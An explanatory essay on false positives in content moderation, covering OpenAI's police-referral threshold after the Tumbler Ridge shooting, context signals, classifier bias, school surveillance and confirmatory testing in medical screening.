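The strongest response to violence against others is a referral to the police. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* reports that in 2025, OpenAI's reviewers could refer a user to the police if they judged that the user posed an imminent threat to other people.

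In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026). The company considered alerting Canadian police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. On February 10, 2026, the account's owner, an 18-year-old, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a local secondary school before taking her own life, according to the German broadcaster DW.

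Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported eleven days later that OpenAI had banned the account but made no referral. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, confirmed both and wrote that staff had reviewed the account and had not found "credible and imminent planning". The detector had therefore worked, and so had the first human decision, to ban the account, but the case was missed at the last threshold, for referral.

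The ban did not keep the attacker off the service. OpenAI discovered a second account only after her name became public.

Accounts differ on how close the decision was. The law firm Edelson writes in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to contact the police. Edelson is campaigning for OpenAI to disclose what it knew, so its account is partisan. Jung (2026), a Korean lawyer writing for the news site iNews24, notes that plaintiffs make a similar allegation and that OpenAI denies that a particular executive was involved. No court has yet established how specific the conversations were, or whether a report would have prevented the attack.

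OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for referral. *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) still requires an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others", but the user doesn't have to mention a target, a weapon or a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account under the new rules.

### What a lower threshold costs

Nobody has published the figures needed to measure how many harmless users a company would report under a looser rule, so this example uses invented ones. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 million users will attack someone within a year and will discuss violence with the chatbot beforehand. The company bans 10,000 accounts for violent content, including those of 8 of the 10 future attackers. It then decides which of the banned users to report.

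| Rule for telling the police | Future attackers reported | Others reported | Share of reports that concern a future attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user states a target, means and time | 2 | 50 | 3.8% |
| The conversation suggests imminent danger | 5 | 1,000 | 0.5% |
| The company banned the account for violent content | 8 | 9,992 | 0.08% |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds reports of three attackers and 950 people who would not have attacked anyone, or about 320 such people for each attacker. Moving to the third adds reports of another three attackers and about 3,000 other people for each of them. Reporting every ban would have alerted the police to the Tumbler Ridge account in June 2025. The second rule would have done so too, if O'Leary is right about the new criteria.

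By the cost formula, the middle rule is better than the strictest one if a missed attack is more than 320 times as bad as a mistaken report, assuming the police prevent every attack they hear about. If they prevented one in ten, the ratio would have to exceed 3,200. Many people would still consider a school shooting more than 3,200 times as bad as a short visit from an officer. But some visits go badly, and OpenAI has argued, in a statement that Edelson quotes, that officers who arrive unannounced could cause a young person "distress". Some of the people in the table's third column may also need help or have made criminal threats, so some reports about them may be useful.

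Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that OpenAI made more than 200 police referrals between July and September 2026. If the service had 500 million users, that pace would equal about 160 referrals a year for every 100 million users, which is between the figures for the first and second rules in the example. The company did not disclose how many conversations or accounts the referrals came from, how many led to charges, or how the number compared with earlier quarters.

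Even complete records might not show which referrals were correct. In one of the cases that OpenAI cited as a success, police accused a Brazilian farmer of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack officers. He spent 54 days in custody and must stay away from the boy. His lawyer denies his guilt and objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The record would look much the same whether police had prevented a murder or arrested an innocent man, because no murder would have taken place in either case.

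Legal pressure now favors more referrals. Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI in April 2026, and another 30 followed in September, according to Jung. British Columbia's government then sued in California over the failure to warn the police, as Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026) reports. Jung points out that a company that screens conversations may face greater liability than one that doesn't, and that under Korean law, giving a user's messages to the police can also bring a privacy claim. Unlike the families of the dead, who know which report they wanted, a wrongly reported user may never learn what happened. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

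## What context reveals that a single item does not

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) describes a San Francisco father who noticed in February 2021 that his toddler's penis was swollen and photographed it to track the problem. A nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment the next morning. The father's Android phone copied the photos to Google's servers, where a classifier for new abuse material flagged them. Two days later Google disabled his account. Police obtained his searches, location history, messages and files with a warrant, and the investigator concluded that "no crime occurred". Google still refused to restore the account.

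The reporter, who saw the photographs, thought the decision to flag them was understandable because they were explicit pictures of a child's genitals. The classifier had correctly identified their content, but the photographs did not show the nurse's request. Google's procedure also called for a human moderator to confirm such flags. Claire Lilley, Google's head of child safety operations, said reviewers had seen no rash or redness. They had looked for a medical purpose in the photographs, but the best evidence of one was in the family's messages to the health care provider, which were on another company's system.

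The same thing happened a day later to a father in Houston, whose pediatrician had asked for pictures of an infection. Police cleared him after he showed a detective his messages with the doctor. Pixel Envy's *From 2022, on Google's Account Locking Practices* cites a later update from the reporter, who said neither father got his account back.

### Kinds of context signal

The evidence that can settle such a case falls into five groups.

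| Signal | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding conversation | Whether words are a threat, a joke or a quotation | A hostile thread can make a harmless reply look worse |
| Speaker and audience | Who made the item, who received it and how they know each other | The service may guess an age or a relationship wrongly |
| Purpose | Medicine, news, fiction, research or counter-speech (speech that answers abuse) | Anyone can claim a purpose |
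| Account history | Whether the item fits a long pattern | Earlier flags may have been wrong |
| Metadata | When, where and from which device someone sent the item | Travel or a new phone can look like a hijacking |

The conversation around a short text can reverse its meaning. Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, give the example of "Keep the hell out", which looks hostile until the reader learns that someone had just asked for the title of a "hell out" movie. Meaning can also depend on who is speaking to whom. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, constructed the message "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is a grooming tactic from an unknown adult to a 13-year-old but harmless from an older sibling planning a surprise present. They know of no public test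 collection with such pairs for grooming, coercion or scams in any language.

The owner of an account may not have made the item. The New York Times reported that a nine-year-old in Colorado used his mother's old smartphone to upload a video of himself dancing naked, and that it took her weeks to find out why Google had closed her account (quoted in Michael Tsai's blog post *Google Changes Appeals Process for Suspected Child Abuse Images*, 2023). The NZ Herald carries a similar story about an Australian mother and her seven-year-old son.

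An item's purpose is sometimes clear from the item alone. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe an early OpenAI classifier whose labeling rules put medical and educational sexual content, and hateful statements quoted for commentary, in separate harmless categories. But they acknowledge that the rules count "I will kill you" as violence even though it may be acceptable in fiction. No labeling rule can supply the context of the surrounding novel if the input contains only the sentence.

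### Context as a likelihood ratio

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, a context signal multiplies the odds that an item is harmful by one more likelihood ratio. Suppose a detector has flagged 1,000 pictures, of which 50 are harmful, so each flag has a 5% chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 19. To raise the probability to 50%, a signal must be 19 times as common among the harmful pictures as among the harmless ones.

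Sending the picture to a stranger might be such a signal. If 38% of the harmful pictures and 2% of the harmless ones were sent to strangers, the signal is present for 19 harmful pictures and 19 harmless ones, so its presence raises the probability of harm from 5% to 50%. Among the other 962 flags, 31 are harmful, so its absence lowers the probability only from 5% to 3.2%. The presence of a signal can therefore be much stronger evidence than its absence.

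Context can also clear people. Suppose a message to a clinic precedes 10% of the harmless flagged pictures and 0.5% of the harmful ones. The likelihood ratio is 1 to 20, so finding such a message lowers the probability that a flagged picture is harmful from 5% to about 0.3%. But 90% of the harmless pictures have no such message, so the check barely helps their owners.

### Signals that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if each signal adds information the others do not already contain. Suppose that accounts less than a week old sent 20 of the 50 harmful pictures and 38 of the 950 harmless ones. By itself, this signal has a likelihood ratio of 10. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 19 by this ratio and by the ratio of 19 for sending to a stranger gives odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of 91%.

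Suppose that most people who send pictures to strangers use new accounts, whatever their intentions. Of the 19 harmful pictures sent to strangers, 17 came from new accounts, and so did 14 of the 19 harmless ones. When both signals are present, the true probability that a picture is harmful is 17 out of 31, or 55%. The correct multiplier for the account's age is its likelihood ratio among pictures sent to strangers, which is only about 1.2.

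A company can avoid the mistake by counting how many of the flags with both signals were confirmed by reviewers. But combinations of signals quickly become rare as more signals are added. With only 31 flags that have both, the true share of confirmed flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%.

Double counting is easy to overlook when a model has already used the context. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, a paper from December 2025, includes a prompt that combines the rule and the post with the account's name, biography and stated country. The model's probability already reflects these details, so a later stage that adjusts for the biography counts it a second time.

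### Whether the preceding conversation changes human judgments

Experiments on context mostly concern insults and hate speech, which are far more common than the harms in the previous sections and much easier to study. In *Toxicity Detection*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) gave 250 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages to two groups of raters. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the previous comment and the discussion's title. The two groups' majority labels differed on 13 comments (5.2%), of which the group with context labelled nine toxic and four non-toxic.

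On Twitter the effect was larger and went mostly the other way. Menini, Palmero Aprosio and Tonelli (2021), in *Abuse is Contextual, What about NLP?*, had three raters judge each of 8,018 tweets, first with the preceding conversation and about three months later without it. Raters called 18% of the tweets abusive in isolation and 10% in context. Swearing explains much of the difference. The correlation between profanity and the label "abusive" was 0.77 without the conversation and 0.39 with it, because friends often swear at each other without meaning offense.

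Anuchitanukul, Ive and Specia (2021), in *Revisiting Contextual Toxicity Detection in Conversations*, examined the 1,070 tweets whose label had changed. Of these, 81% had changed from toxic to harmless. One of the researchers judged that context had been necessary in 55% of the cases. The rest were rater mistakes in one of the two rounds (31%) or tweets too unclear for either label (14%). Asking people twice therefore produces many changes unrelated to context.

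About one label in eight changed across all tweets, but the share was much larger among tweets flagged as abusive, which are the only ones a moderation system acts on. Raters without context called 1,472 tweets abusive, and roughly 870 of these, or 59%, lost the label once raters saw the conversation. If context was really needed in 55% of those cases too, then about a third of the tweets that looked abusive in isolation lost the label because of context.

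Xenos and colleagues repeated the comparison with 10,000 comments from news sites. Five new raters saw each comment with the one before it, and the researchers compared their votes with the original raters' votes on the comment alone. With context, the share of raters who found a comment toxic fell for 24% of comments, rose for 10% and stayed the same for 66%. The yes-or-no label stayed the same for almost 95%. Because different people rated the comments in the two conditions, some of these changes may be due to differences between the raters rather than the context.

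Whether context makes an item look more or less harmful probably depends on the setting. Tweets often contain banter between friends, whereas Wikipedia's discussion pages are a place for disputes, where a polite-looking reply may be sarcastic. The Wikipedia result is based on only 13 changed labels. In some settings context will mainly reveal missed harm, so a company can't assume that it will always reduce false alarms.

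### Whether context helps machines

Adding the previous comment did not improve any of the classifiers that Pavlopoulos and colleagues tried. Xenos and colleagues found one reason when they gave the previous comment to Perspective, Google's widely used toxicity detector. It made fewer errors only on comments whose meaning clearly depended on context, and these are so rare that the improvement disappears in an average over all comments. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection*, from October 2025, reviews later work and reports that some studies gained 2 to 6 points in F1, a score that combines precision and recall. In others, general background information made no difference or worsened results.

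Language models can also read a platform's written rules. *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (Thomas, Kelley and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of a language model given Google's policies with those of trained raters on 50,000 comments. The model agreed with the raters about 90% of the time on hate speech, harassment and violent extremism. Half of the comments in each test were violations, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. In a separate trial, the model highlighted relevant passages for human raters, whose precision and recall both rose by 9 to 11 percentage points.

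A model can have the moderation rules and still lack the facts it needs to apply them. For example, a rule that permits medical photographs is of little help to a model given only the photograph. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (July 2026) argues that moderation depends on context, time and intention, and that a model's decisions reflect past language instead of a community's current usage.

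Supplying the conversation does not guarantee a better judgment either. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) compared language models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. Claude Haiku 5.5, an Anthropic model, flagged 12% of the harmless comments with no "you" or related form, and 51% of those with four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%, respectively. Haiku also flagged a friendly recommendation to read an article, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

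Replies deep in a thread address someone as "you" more often, so the model's ratings wrongly showed conversations becoming more toxic as they went on. Among replies, the model overstated the change in toxicity by 1.29 percentage points per level of the thread. When Yue added the comment being answered to the input, the error grew to 1.59 points, even though that comment should have made clear that "you" was only part of a normal reply. A larger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did no better with the extra comment. The crowd raters who saw both comments found no increase in toxicity deeper in the thread.

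*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) is a harder test built from Reddit threads in six languages. Native speakers read just under 3,000 comments in the context of their threads and labeled them, including what each comment implied about its target. Language models did better than chance but left much room for improvement. Many disagreements between the native speakers reflected defensible readings of the same comment, so a comment may not have a single correct label even when the full thread is available. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (November 2026) notes that most existing systems still classify comments in isolation.

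### Dialect and the speaker

A detector that ignores the speaker can have very different error rates for different groups. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained a classifier on a widely used collection of labeled tweets. It wrongly marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in English associated with white speakers. Its overall accuracy was still higher for tweets in African American English, at 94.3% against 87.5%, because so many of them were labeled offensive in the test data.

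These rates limit how much evidence a flag can provide. Even with perfect sensitivity, a flag's likelihood ratio would be 2.2 for African American English and 11 for the other group. If 5% of each group's tweets were really offensive, a flag would be correct at most 10% of the time for African American English and 37% for the other group.

Part of the bias comes from the human labels. Sap and colleagues asked raters whether tweets in African American English could offend anyone, on a scale from 0 (no) to 1 (yes). The average was 0.55 when raters saw only the tweet and 0.44 when they also learned its likely dialect. This context improves the labels without any information about the individual author.

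Newer systems have similar problems. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) found that a popular toxicity model scored African American English 1.8 times as toxic as standard American English, on average. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested reward models, which score possible answers during the training of a language model. The reward models agreed with human preferences about 4% less often on texts in African American Language, and often preferred the mainstream version of a text. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open moderation systems in eleven languages on pairs of harmful and harmless messages that look alike. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system did worse than an individual native speaker.

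### Homework and jokes in school monitoring

American schools use software to monitor students, whose ordinary schoolwork includes essays about violence and mental health. Lurye (2025) obtained records from Lawrence, Kansas, for the Associated Press investigation *Schools are using AI to spy on students*. A program called Gaggle had reported more than 1,200 incidents there in ten months, and school officials dismissed almost two-thirds of them. Over 200 were false alarms from homework. Students in one photography class had to go to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures, but backup copies showed that the software was wrong.

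A precision of about one-third is much better than that of most examples in the sections above, and officials credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. An alert may lead only to a short talk with a counselor, but police in Tennessee arrested a 13-year-old girl over a message in a school chat. Friends had teased her about her tan and called her "Mexican". When one of them asked about her plans for Thursday, she replied with an offensive joke about killing Mexicans.

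The girl's mother said the preceding messages in the same chat showed that her message was not a threat. The family's lawsuit says officers interrogated and strip-searched the girl and did not let her parents speak to her until the next day. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school had not used the software as intended, and that he wished it had treated the message as a teachable moment. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately, which leaves little time to consider context.

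Fiction causes false alarms too. *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence* describes a student who had to see the principal about a short story with a mildly violent scene. She attended an arts school in Vancouver, Washington, where about one student in four had set off an alert, compared with one in ten across the district. Students there may do more creative writing, or more of them may need help, and it is impossible to distinguish these explanations from the alert counts alone.

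Much of this context would be easy to check. A school knows which documents belong to an assignment, and a program that used this information could send an essay to the teacher who set it instead of to the principal. But a student in real distress may write about it in an assignment, so the fact that an essay was assigned should lower the estimated probability of harm without reducing it to zero.

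### Verified access

A company can also collect context before anyone makes a request. Through verified-access programs, AI companies loosen some restrictions for people in security or biology who prove who they are and what they do. Verification splits users into two groups with different base rates.

Suppose 100,000 users ask a chatbot how to break into computers, and 100 of them are attackers. The company verifies 80,000 honest users and, by mistake, five attackers. Its monitor flags 90% of attackers (its sensitivity) and 10% of honest users (its false-positive rate).

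| | All users | Unverified | Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users | 99,900 | 19,900 | 80,000 |
| Attackers | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Base rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Precision of a flag | 0.9% | 4.1% | 0.06% |

If the company stops blocking verified users, the number of honest users it wrongly blocks falls from 9,990 to 1,990, and the number of attackers it misses rises from 10 to between 14 and 15. The exemption is worthwhile if missing an attacker is less than about 1,800 times as bad as blocking an honest user. That may be true for routine security work, but it is hardly true for biological weapons. There, a company has good reason to exempt only narrow topics and keep monitoring the verified users.

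Verification may be less useful than the example suggests, because attackers may try harder than honest users to qualify. But professionals' requests resemble attacks more than other people's do, so exempting professionals would remove more false alarms than the table shows.

Verification misses people whose work only touches on the subject. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a user posting as tanwe alleges that OpenAI closed a ChatGPT account after the user, a recruiter, pasted in job applicants' résumés containing terms such as "penetration testing" and "exploit development", and that nobody read the appeal. An OpenAI representative moved the case to a private support ticket, and the public thread does not show what the company found. If the allegations are true, a program for security researchers might not have covered a recruiter. Students, hobbyists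 and independent researchers may also find it hard to document a legitimate purpose.

### The privacy cost

The context needed to judge one picture is usually other private material. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights organization, Google's staff looked through Mark's whole collection of photographs of family and friends. Google now says that after it identifies abuse material, it may examine surrounding content and account metadata to choose a proportionate response and find more such material. Anyone who appeals agrees to a review of the account's data, so a wrongly accused parent must give up more privacy to correct a mistake that already exposed a private picture.

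Collecting context also burdens people whom no detector flagged, such as the friend at the other end of a conversation. If a company collected 20 neighboring messages for each of the 9.6 million false flags in the Microsoft example, it would process 192 million messages belonging to innocent people.

Current and former students have sued the Lawrence school district over its monitoring, alleging "drag-net searches" without any suspicion of wrongdoing, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court*. Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* reports that the district asked the judge to dismiss the case partly because it had stopped using Gaggle, but it had switched to a competitor's similar product. Gaggle scans emails, documents and images in school accounts both during and outside school hours, according to Northwestern Journal of Technology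 and Intellectual Property's *Beyond the Classroom*.

A service can limit the intrusion by fetching context only where it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from the comment alone, whether seeing the previous comment would change people's judgment. Given one context-sensitive comment and one that was not, the model ranked the context-sensitive comment higher 80% of the time. A service using a similar model could avoid reading most conversations, though it would sometimes miss context that would have cleared a user.

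### False purposes and biased histories

A stated purpose is weak evidence because anyone can state one. Once offenders learn that a message to a clinic clears a picture, they can send one. If such messages came to precede 5% of the harmful pictures in the earlier example instead of 0.5%, a message would lower the probability of harm only from 5% to 2.6%. Evidence is more reliable if someone else created it before the flag, as the nurse did by asking Mark's family for photographs. A company that accepts only such evidence will wrongly penalize people who have an honest purpose and no record of it.

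When account history is used to judge users, past false positives count against them. Suppose a service restricts anyone with three flags, and two users each post 20 harmless messages. If errors are independent and occur at the false-positive rates Sap and colleagues measured, the user writing in African American English would reach three flags 99.9% of the time, and the other user 27% of the time. Counting only flags that reviewers have confirmed would help, as long as the reviewers do not share the classifier's bias.

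Searching an account after a flag can also turn up harmless material that looks suspicious. When Google reviewed Mark's account, it found a six-month-old video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman, which the company also considered problematic. Mark did not remember the video but thought he had probably filmed his wife and son one morning. If one harmless family picture in 10,000 looks suspicious to a stranger, a collection of 20,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one. Even if every offender's account contained a suspicious-looking picture, finding one would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2.

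## How screening medicine confirms a positive result

Context can settle a flag, and so can a second test, which medicine relies on heavily. In a well-run screening program, doctors follow up a positive result with a different test, and they do not diagnose or treat anyone until that test confirms the result.

Raffle, Pollock and Harding-Edgar, in *Covid-19 mass testing programmes*, explain why screening needs such a rule. A clinician who tests a sick patient usually knows the person, can explain the test's limits and can judge whether the result makes sense. Mass testing lacks these safeguards, so the program must provide its own.

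### What must exist before screening starts

Wilson and Jungner list ten principles for deciding whether to screen for a disease. Some concern the test itself, which should be suitable and acceptable to the people who take it. Four deal with what happens after a positive result:

- Facilities for diagnosis and treatment should be available.
- An accepted treatment should exist for people who turn out to have the disease.
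- Doctors should agree on whom to treat as patients.
- The cost of finding cases, including diagnosis and treatment, should be in proportion to medical spending as a whole.

The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers on screening, requires an agreed policy on how to investigate people with positive results and what choices to offer them. Enough staff and facilities for diagnosis and treatment must be in place before a screening program begins. The committee also wants evidence from randomized trials that the program reduces deaths or illness, and the benefits must outweigh harms such as false positives.

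The timing matters because positive results arrive from the first day. A program that screens two million people a year and flags 3.5% of them gives 70,000 people an unexplained result, and without enough clinics they would wait for months. Newman and Kohn note that one reason useful screening sometimes does not happen is that some hospitals lack the confidence, competence and capacity to deal with positive results.

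Agreement on what counts as a case matters too. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Britain counted anyone whose test found the virus's genetic material as a case, whether or not the infection was still active. Raffle and colleagues objected that this included people who had already recovered. Repeating the test would not have excluded them, because it was correctly detecting genetic material that remained after the infection had ended. Raffle and colleagues also warned that without a good system, the main results of mass testing would be unwarranted interventions, confusion, mistrust and wasted laboratory capacity.

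### Two tests in series

Suppose 100,000 people take a test with 99.5% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity for a disease that affects 0.1% of them. The test flags 99 or 100 of the 100 sick people and about 500 of the 99,900 healthy ones, so its precision is about 17%. Everyone who tests positive then takes a second test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The precision after both tests depends on whether they make the same mistakes.

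| | Sick people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test alone | 99.5 | 499.5 | 17% |
| Both tests, with independent errors | 98.5 | 5 | 95% |
| Both tests, when half of the first test's false positives also fool the second | 98.5 | 252 | 28% |

A positive result on an independent second test multiplies the odds of disease by 99, the test's likelihood ratio. If half of the healthy people who reach the second test are certain to test positive again, the ratio falls to about 2. To reach 90% precision, the second test can wrongly flag only 11 of the 500 healthy people who take it, or about 2%.

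The second test's published specificity would not reveal this problem. If all 99,900 healthy people took a test with 99% specificity, it would wrongly flag 999 of them. Those 999 could include all 500 people whom the first test had wrongly flagged, and then the second test would confirm every mistake and precision would not improve. A program therefore needs to measure its confirmatory test's specificity on people who have already had a false positive on the first test.

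The arithmetic shows that the second test's errors must have different causes from the first's. Repeating the same test corrects random mistakes, such as a laboratory error, but if a harmless feature of the patient caused the first false alarm, it will probably cause another. Medical programs avoid this by measuring a different substance, taking a new sample, waiting, or asking another person.

Confirmatory testing also misses some sick people, because they must test positive twice to be diagnosed. It misses few in this example, but a second test with 80% sensitivity would wrongly clear about 20 of the 100 sick people.

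### HIV tests

HIV testing separates the two kinds of error well. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended this sequence in 2014:

1. A screening assay looks for antibodies against HIV and for p24, a protein from the virus itself.
2. If the result is positive, a differentiation assay looks separately for antibodies against HIV-1 and HIV-2, the two types of the virus.
3. If the differentiation assay is negative or unclear, a nucleic-acid test looks for the genetic material of HIV-1.

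The screening assay can react to an unrelated antibody that resembles one against HIV. The differentiation assay uses different viral proteins to catch antibodies, but it still depends on them, so its errors may not be fully independent of the screening assay's. The nucleic-acid test does not depend on antibodies.

The third step also protects against missed infections. Someone infected very recently may have the virus in the blood but no antibodies yet. The screening assay can then detect p24 while the differentiation assay finds no antibodies, and a rule that required both to be positive would miss a highly infectious patient. When the two tests disagree, the patient therefore gets a third test instead of an all-clear.

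Screening tests wrongly flag about 2 in every 1,000 uninfected people. If 1 person in 1,000 has an undiagnosed infection, about a third of positive results are correct. If 1 in 10,000 does, only about 5% are. Confirming a positive result is cheap and causes almost no physical harm, since the laboratory can often use blood from the same visit. The main harm of a false positive is a few days of fear, as long as nobody presents the screening result as a diagnosis.

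### Newborn blood spots

Shortly after birth, a nurse or midwife pricks a baby's heel and dries a few drops of blood on a card, which a laboratory tests for several rare disorders. Some initial tests produce many false alarms. To screen for cystic fibrosis, the laboratory measures a pancreatic protein that is high in affected babies but also in many healthy ones. For congenital adrenal hyperplasia, a disorder of hormone production, it measures a hormone that is often high in premature or sick babies.

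Many programs therefore run a second-tier test on the same card before contacting the family. For cystic fibrosis, the laboratory looks for disease-causing variants in the relevant gene. For the hormone disorder, it can use mass spectrometry, which distinguishes hormones that the initial test may confuse.

If a disorder affects 1 baby in 15,000 and the initial test flags 0.5% of all babies, the laboratory has 75 flags for each affected baby, a precision of 1.3%. A second-tier test that clears 90% of the flagged healthy babies leaves about eight flags and raises the precision to 12%, and the families of the roughly 67 babies it clears are never told of a suspected disorder.

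Retesting the same card cannot detect a mistake such as a switch between two babies' cards, because the blood still comes from the wrong child. Smith and colleagues, who described the newborn with a false positive for a 1-in-250,000 disorder, point out that when a test is highly specific, human error can matter more than how the test itself works. Doctors therefore take a new sample before making a diagnosis.

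They also suggested that laboratories keep a running count of a new test's false positives for doctors to consult. Their best estimate of the precision in the newborn's case was 5.3%. One earlier false positive among the 13,000 babies already screened would have lowered that estimate to 2.7%.

### Lung nodules

Lung cancer screening uses low-dose CT scans of people who have smoked heavily. The scans often show small spots, called nodules, most of which are scars or other harmless growths. Taking tissue from a nodule is risky because the needle can make the lung collapse. For many nodules, doctors instead repeat the scan after a few months.

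A second scan the next day would show the same scar, and the radiologist would mistake it for cancer again. Waiting adds information because cancers grow. A tumor that doubles in volume every 200 days grows by about 37% in three months, while a scar stays the same size. The tumor's diameter increases by only 11%, which is hard to see in a small nodule, so some screening programs use software to measure volume.

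Two large trials show how much the definition of a positive result matters. In the American National Lung Screening Trial, whose main results appeared in 2011, 24% of scans were positive, and about 4% of the positives were cancer. The Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial, published in 2020, repeated the scan for nodules of intermediate size and counted them as positive only if they were growing fast. About 2% of its scans led to a referral, and 44% of the people referred had lung cancer.

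The gap between the American and Dutch figures overstates the difference in patients' experience, because many Americans with a "positive" scan were also just scanned again. But Dutch participants with a stable nodule never received a positive result. The drawback was that 9% of those screened had at least one additional scan, which meant more radiation and months of uncertainty, and any tumor had longer to grow. Waiting to repeat a scan is therefore a good test only when a short delay does little harm.

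### Prenatal tests for very rare conditions

Prenatal blood tests show the risk of skipping or misunderstanding confirmation. The tests examine DNA fragments in the pregnant woman's blood. They are fairly reliable for Down's syndrome, but laboratories also offer them for much rarer genetic disorders. StatsChat's *Why screening is hard* (2022), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, cites a New York Times investigation that found at least 80% of positive results from a group of these tests were wrong.

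Because the disorders are so rare, a laboratory may still be able to truthfully call such a test more than 99.9% accurate, and a woman who reads that figure may think her positive result is almost certainly correct.

In April 2022 the US Food and Drug Administration warned of reports that women had ended pregnancies based on the screening result alone. Confirmatory tests existed, but whether a patient had one depended on her and her doctor understanding that the screening result was provisional. StatsChat adds that follow-up tests are expensive. They also require a needle or tube to collect cells, which carries a small risk of miscarriage, so an anxious patient has a reason to avoid them.

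The choice of follow-up test matters too. Most of the DNA attributed to the fetus in the blood test comes from the placenta, which occasionally has a genetic abnormality that the fetus does not. Chorionic villus sampling also tests cells from the placenta, so it can repeat the false positive. Amniocentesis avoids this error by collecting fetal cells from the surrounding fluid, but doctors perform it later in pregnancy.

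### Mammography

Of the screening programs, breast screening most resembles content review, because people confirm or dismiss most early suspicions by looking at the same images. In Britain, two trained readers examine each mammogram. According to O'Hare's *New research conducted using Google AI can match or exceed radiologists*, the second reader may or may not know the first reader's decision. If they disagree, a third reader or a panel decides, a step called arbitration. Some centers also arbitrate cases where both readers want to recall the woman.

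Women who are recalled have further imaging, such as ultrasound, and a biopsy if the suspicion remains. The readers can all mistake the same harmless shadow for a tumor, but a pathologist examines the tissue itself under a microscope.

In England, 68,664 women were referred for further tests after breast screening in 2023–24, and 16,677 of them had cancer, according to Healthcare Management's *NHS England data reveals record breast screening level*. The precision of a referral was therefore 24%. About 1.95 million women attended screening, so around 3.5% were referred. The following year the program screened 2.15 million women and found 19,291 cancers, or 9.0 per 1,000, according to NHS England's *Women attending first NHS mammogram hits 10 year high* (2026). The British government monitors the rate of referral to assessment as one of the program's standards, according to *Breast screening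 supporting information*.

In a German breast screening study, precision rose between recall and biopsy. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* summarizes the study, which covered 463,094 women and had radiologists read some of the mammograms with AI support. For every 1,000 women in the AI-supported group, radiologists recalled 37 and found 6.7 cancers, a precision of 18%. Among the women who went on to have a biopsy, precision was 64.5%. That implies about ten biopsies per 1,000 women screened, so most of the women recalled did not need one.

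### What arbitration removes

In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) used old mammograms from 45,602 women at two London centers to measure the effect of arbitration. They compared the original pair of human readers with a pair consisting of the first reader and a Google AI system. Pairs of readers from a group of 22 then arbitrated the cases afresh.

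The researchers counted every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening round. This makes the sensitivities look low, because some of the cancers may not have been visible in the original picture.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity if either reader can recall | 55.7% | 65.4% |
| Sensitivity after arbitration | 48.0% | 49.2% |
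| False-positive rate if either reader can recall | 8.7% | 11.8% |
| False-positive rate after arbitration | 3.5% | 3.2% |
| Cases needing arbitration | 3,449 | 5,283 |

Arbitration removed about 60% of the false alarms from the human pair and 73% of those from the pair with AI. It also cut the AI's advantage in finding cancer from nearly ten percentage points to about one. The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where the woman had cancer or later developed it. Of these cancers, 13 had been found at the original screening, 28 appeared between screening rounds and 52 at the next round.

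The arbitrators often had good reason to disagree with the AI. In 36 of the 84 cases where the researchers could compare locations, the AI had marked the wrong part of the breast, so its recommendation was correct only by luck or for reasons it did not show. But in 24 cases it had marked the cancer and nothing else. Warren and colleagues suggest that better explanations from the AI could help readers recognize such cases.

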